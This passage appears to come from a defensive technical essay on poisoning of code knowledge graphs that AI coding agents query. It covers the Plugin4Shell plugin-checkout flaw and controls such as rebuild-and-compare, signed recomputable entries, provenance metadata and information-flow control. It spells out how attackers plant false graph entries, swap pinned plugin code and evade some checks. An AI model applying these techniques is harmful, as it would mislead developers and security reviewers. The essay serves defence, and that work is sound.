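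A team can pin each outside source to a version that someone has reviewed. Git makes this convenient because it computes each commit's identifier from the commit's contents, so any change to the contents changes the identifier. A retrieval index built from a pinned commit should therefore be unaffected if an attacker later takes over the repository. Pinning does not protect against flaws that the reviewer missed, and pinned documentation goes out of date.

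### Plugin4Shell

A pin also does nothing if the software never checks it. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, disclosed this flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four coding agents could install plugins, add-ons that run with the developer's permissions. A marketplace could review a plugin and pin the approved commit. The agent then requested that commit from git but did not confirm that it had received the right one.

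In three of the agents, the attack exploited the way git interprets names. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could name a branch after the pinned commit's identifier. If the attacker made it the default branch, git could fetch the branch instead of the commit. The agent requested the correct identifier and git reported no error, but the code on disk was the attacker's. Gemini CLI fetched commits differently and was vulnerable to a different ambiguous name.

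After the checkout, the agent only needed to get the active commit's identifier from git and compare it with the pin, but that step was missing.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex repeated the flawed checkout during automatic updates, so malicious code could reach an installed plugin without the developer doing anything. AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 18 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

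GitHub replied that it rejects branch and tag names that look like commit identifiers. That protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but AIR's researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. According to Help Net Security, Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow such branch names.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and filter and says its users were not affected, so it has a commercial interest in the story. But the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real.

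Many plugins may have no pin to bypass. Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plugins whose updates carry "no version pinning, no content hash", so reinstalling one fetches whatever is on the default branch at that moment. AIR describes marketplaces that do pin plugins, so the two accounts probably cover different arrangements.

Plugin4Shell is an attack on running code, and nobody has reported using it to poison a code graph. But an ingestion pipeline that checks out pinned repositories could make the same mistake. It would then store entries from the attacker's branch and record the reviewed commit as their source, so anyone who investigated would examine the wrong code.

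### Rebuilding from a known commit

A team can find entries that don't match the code by building a second graph from the source and comparing it with the first. Let G be the graph that agents query and G* a graph freshly built from the same commit with the same parser. For the entries that come from parsing, the differences are

planted or altered = G − G*

missing or altered = G* − G

The invented sanitiser and its two edges would appear in the first set. If the attacker had also deleted the direct call from processUserRequest to ExecuteDatabaseQuery, that edge would appear in the second set. A falsified property would appear in both sets, with a different value in each.

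Rebuilding the graph from the code and comparing it with the old graph removes the fifth precondition for Oracle Poisoning, that nothing checks the graph against the code. Surprisingly, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues don't include this check in their table of defences. Comparing the graphs is better than just overwriting the old one, because overwriting would remove the false entries along with the evidence that somebody had planted them.

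The rebuild should run on a separate machine, since a compromised pipeline would produce the same false entries twice. The comparison also has to leave out everything a parser can't reproduce, such as review records and summaries written by a language model, and an attacker who knows this will put the false entry there.

Completely rebuilding a very large graph may take too much compute to do often, and checking a random sample is a poor substitute. If three of 42 million nodes are false, a 1% sample has only about a 3% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.99³). Checking entries when a query returns them makes more sense, because those entries are about to influence an answer.

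### An entry that the tool can recompute

Suppose each entry stored enough information for a tool to reproduce it:

e = (x, c, f, r, v)

Here x is the claim, such as "processUserRequest calls ExecuteDatabaseQuery", c is the commit, f is the file, r is the range of lines and v is the version of the parser. The pipeline computes a hash of all five and signs it with a private key k that nobody else holds:

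s = Sign(k, H(e))

When a query returns the entry, the tool uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature s is valid for the entry. Then it opens file f at commit c, runs version v of the parser on the lines in r, and confirms that the result contains x. If either check fails, the tool withholds the entry or reports the failure.

An attacker who writes the invented sanitiser directly into the database can't produce the signature, so the node fails the first check. Copying a signature from a genuine node doesn't help, because the hash covers the claim and wouldn't match. If the attacker has stolen the key or controls the pipeline, the signature is valid, but the node still fails the second check. In one version of the experiment, the false node named InputSanitizer.cs as its file, and a tool that looked there would find no such function.

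An attacker could still pass both checks by restoring an old, correctly signed entry from a commit where the code called a sanitiser that the team has since removed. The entry would pass because its claim was true at that commit. So the tool also has to confirm that the file has not changed between that commit and the one the developer is asking about.

Deletion is harder to detect because a missing entry has no signature to check. The tool can find every call a function makes by parsing the whole function. In SearchController.cs, it would find the direct call to ExecuteDatabaseQuery even if the attacker had removed that edge from the graph. But if the developer asks which functions call ExecuteDatabaseQuery, the missing caller could be in any file. Only a full rebuild, or a signed list of every entry the pipeline produced, would reveal the deletion.

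The property "reviewedBy: security-team" can't pass the second check. It needs a separate record, signed by the code-review system, that names the reviewer and the commit they reviewed, because the code may have changed since then. Whether "parameterized" can pass depends on how its value was produced. If a program derived the value by analysing how the code builds the query, the tool can repeat the analysis. If a language model wrote the value after reading a comment, repeating the process might give a different answer, and a signature can show at most which comment the model read.

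Insecure code that somebody really committed passes both checks. The CodePoisonRAG function that trims a file name instead of checking it would have a real commit, a real file and a valid signature, and the parser would confirm every call it makes. The same is true of a ValidateAndSanitizeInput function that returns its input unchanged. Provenance proves where an entry came from, but not that its code is safe. After someone found the flaw, the team could still use provenance to look up every entry from the same commit or contributor.

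If the tool recomputes an entry from the code, the signature adds little, since a false claim would fail anyway. In this design, the tool uses the graph mainly to find the relevant code, then gets the answer from the code itself. Signatures matter most for claims that the tool can't recompute, such as review records, and for teams that lack the resources to recompute everything.

The extra work should be modest for a query that returns a few functions. The tool could also save each result and reuse it until the file or parser changes, much as Cursor reprocesses only changed files.

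### Provenance in tool results

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose a similar control without the recomputation, but have not built it. Each entry would carry a signed hash linking its current state to the ingestion job, commit or administrative action that produced it, and the MCP server would pass this on to the agent. They wrote in May 2026 that current MCP implementations provide no provenance metadata. CodeGraph returns some of the needed information, namely file paths and line ranges, but not who wrote an entry or when.

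A team could have its MCP server add the commit and author to each result today, without waiting for a change to the protocol, because the server controls what its replies contain. A shared standard would mainly help agents and other software interpret those fields consistently across products.

The researchers suggest three fields, createdBy, lastModifiedAt and modificationSource, and say they would have flagged all five of their node-creation attacks. That would be true only if the attacker couldn't fill in the fields. If createdBy is an ordinary property, anyone who can write a false node can also enter "ingestion pipeline" as its creator. The database has to set the value from the login, and if everyone shares one login, the field can't identify the person responsible.

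Relying on the model to interpret these fields would also be risky, because warning labels helped little in the experiments by Bronder and by Yang and colleagues. Before the model sees any entries, a program can drop those whose signatures fail verification.

### Checking property changes against commits

Read-only access stops an attacker from falsifying a property through the agent's connection, but not by other routes. To catch changes made by those routes, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest that a program look for a commit, pull request or work item that could explain them, for example when "parameterized" switches from false to true. They call a change with no such match "a high-fidelity anomaly signal", but leave testing the method to future work.

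The idea is good, but the signal may be noisier than expected, because a parser upgrade could correct thousands of properties in one night without any commit to the code. A missing work item would be weak evidence of tampering, but a missing commit is much stronger evidence, because a function's code can't change in the repository without one.

An attacker could get around a simple version of the check by waiting for an unrelated commit to DatabaseExecutor.cs and changing the property the same day. To prevent this, the program would have to confirm that the commit changed the lines that build the query. If it has to find those lines anyway, it might as well analyse them and work out the correct value.

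Review properties need a different comparison, because reviewing a function doesn't change its code. The false values in the experiment included a review date of 15 March 2026. A program could look for that review in the code-review system, and its absence would be suspicious if the team records all its reviews there.

This check could also catch a false claim that arrived through the pipeline, which a signature alone would not reveal. If an issue comment led a language model to mark the database function as safe, the graph would contain a change with no matching commit in the repository.

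### Information-flow control

Instead of deciding whether an entry is true, a system can limit what an agent does with information from doubtful sources. This is called information-flow control. Each piece of data carries a label for how far the system trusts its source, and anything computed from several pieces gets the lowest label among them:

label(y) = min(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

Suppose that entries from the pipeline have a high integrity label and entries from interactive sessions have a low one. If an agent reads the entry for the invented sanitiser and concludes that the search page is safe, that conclusion also gets a low label. The agent may still report it, but a fixed rule outside the model could prevent the agent from closing the security ticket or approving a merge until a person has checked, even if the model treats the entry as true.

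Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues cite *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) as a complementary approach that enforces integrity policies at the interface between agents and their tools, but they did not test it on a poisoned graph.

The method depends on the labels being right. If the system trusted everything the pipeline wrote, a false claim from a wiki page would get a high-trust label, so the label has to come from the original document. A strict system could also become tiresome, because coding agents constantly read issues, outside documentation and other people's code, and a single low-trust passage would lower the label of everything the agent concluded from it. A team that had to approve every action would probably start approving actions without looking.

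### OWASP and MITRE

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues place Oracle Poisoning under the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the security organisation OWASP published in December 2025. They say the list identifies excessive agency and inadequate access control as systemic risks when agents connect to tools. Those risks cover an MCP connection that lets every user write to the graph. The list is less helpful against a false document that enters the graph through the proper channel, without anyone exceeding their permissions.

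They also asked MITRE to add a separate category for such attacks to ATLAS, whose entry on poisoned tool data already partly covers them. For now, they classify the attack as "Stored Data Manipulation" in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. That category suits a direct edit to a graph database, so a team's existing plans for detecting database tampering may be a reasonable place to start.

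### Controls against each way in

The table compares the controls against four ways false or harmful entries can reach an agent. Most of the judgements are based on how each control works, because few of the controls have been tested.

| Control | Status | Entry written through an agent's connection | Compromised pipeline or index upload | False claim in a document the pipeline reads | Insecure code that someone committed |
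|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Available | Blocks it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Separate pipeline account | Available | Blocks it if all other accounts are read-only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Write log | Available | Can reveal it afterwards | Shows a routine write | Shows a routine write | Shows a routine write |
| Authenticated index uploads | Available | No effect | Blocks strangers, but not a compromised pipeline | No effect | No effect |
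| Pinned sources, with the pin verified | Available | No effect | No effect | Blocks changes made after the review | Blocks changes made after the review |
| Rebuild and compare | Available | Reveals it if a parser can derive the fact | Reveals it if the rebuild runs elsewhere | No effect on claims taken from prose | No effect |
| Signed entries | Proposed | Reveals additions and alterations | No effect if the pipeline holds the key | Traces the claim to the document | Traces the code to the commit |
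| Recomputing entries from source | Proposed | Reveals it if the code can settle the claim | Reveals it if the code can settle the claim | Reveals it if the code can settle the claim | No effect |
| Checking property changes against commits | Proposed | Reveals a change that no commit explains | Reveals a change that no commit explains | Reveals a change that no commit explains | No effect |
| Information-flow control | Proposed | Limits what the agent can do with it | No effect if the system trusts the pipeline | Limits what the agent can do if the document has a low label | Limits what the agent can do if the code has a low label |
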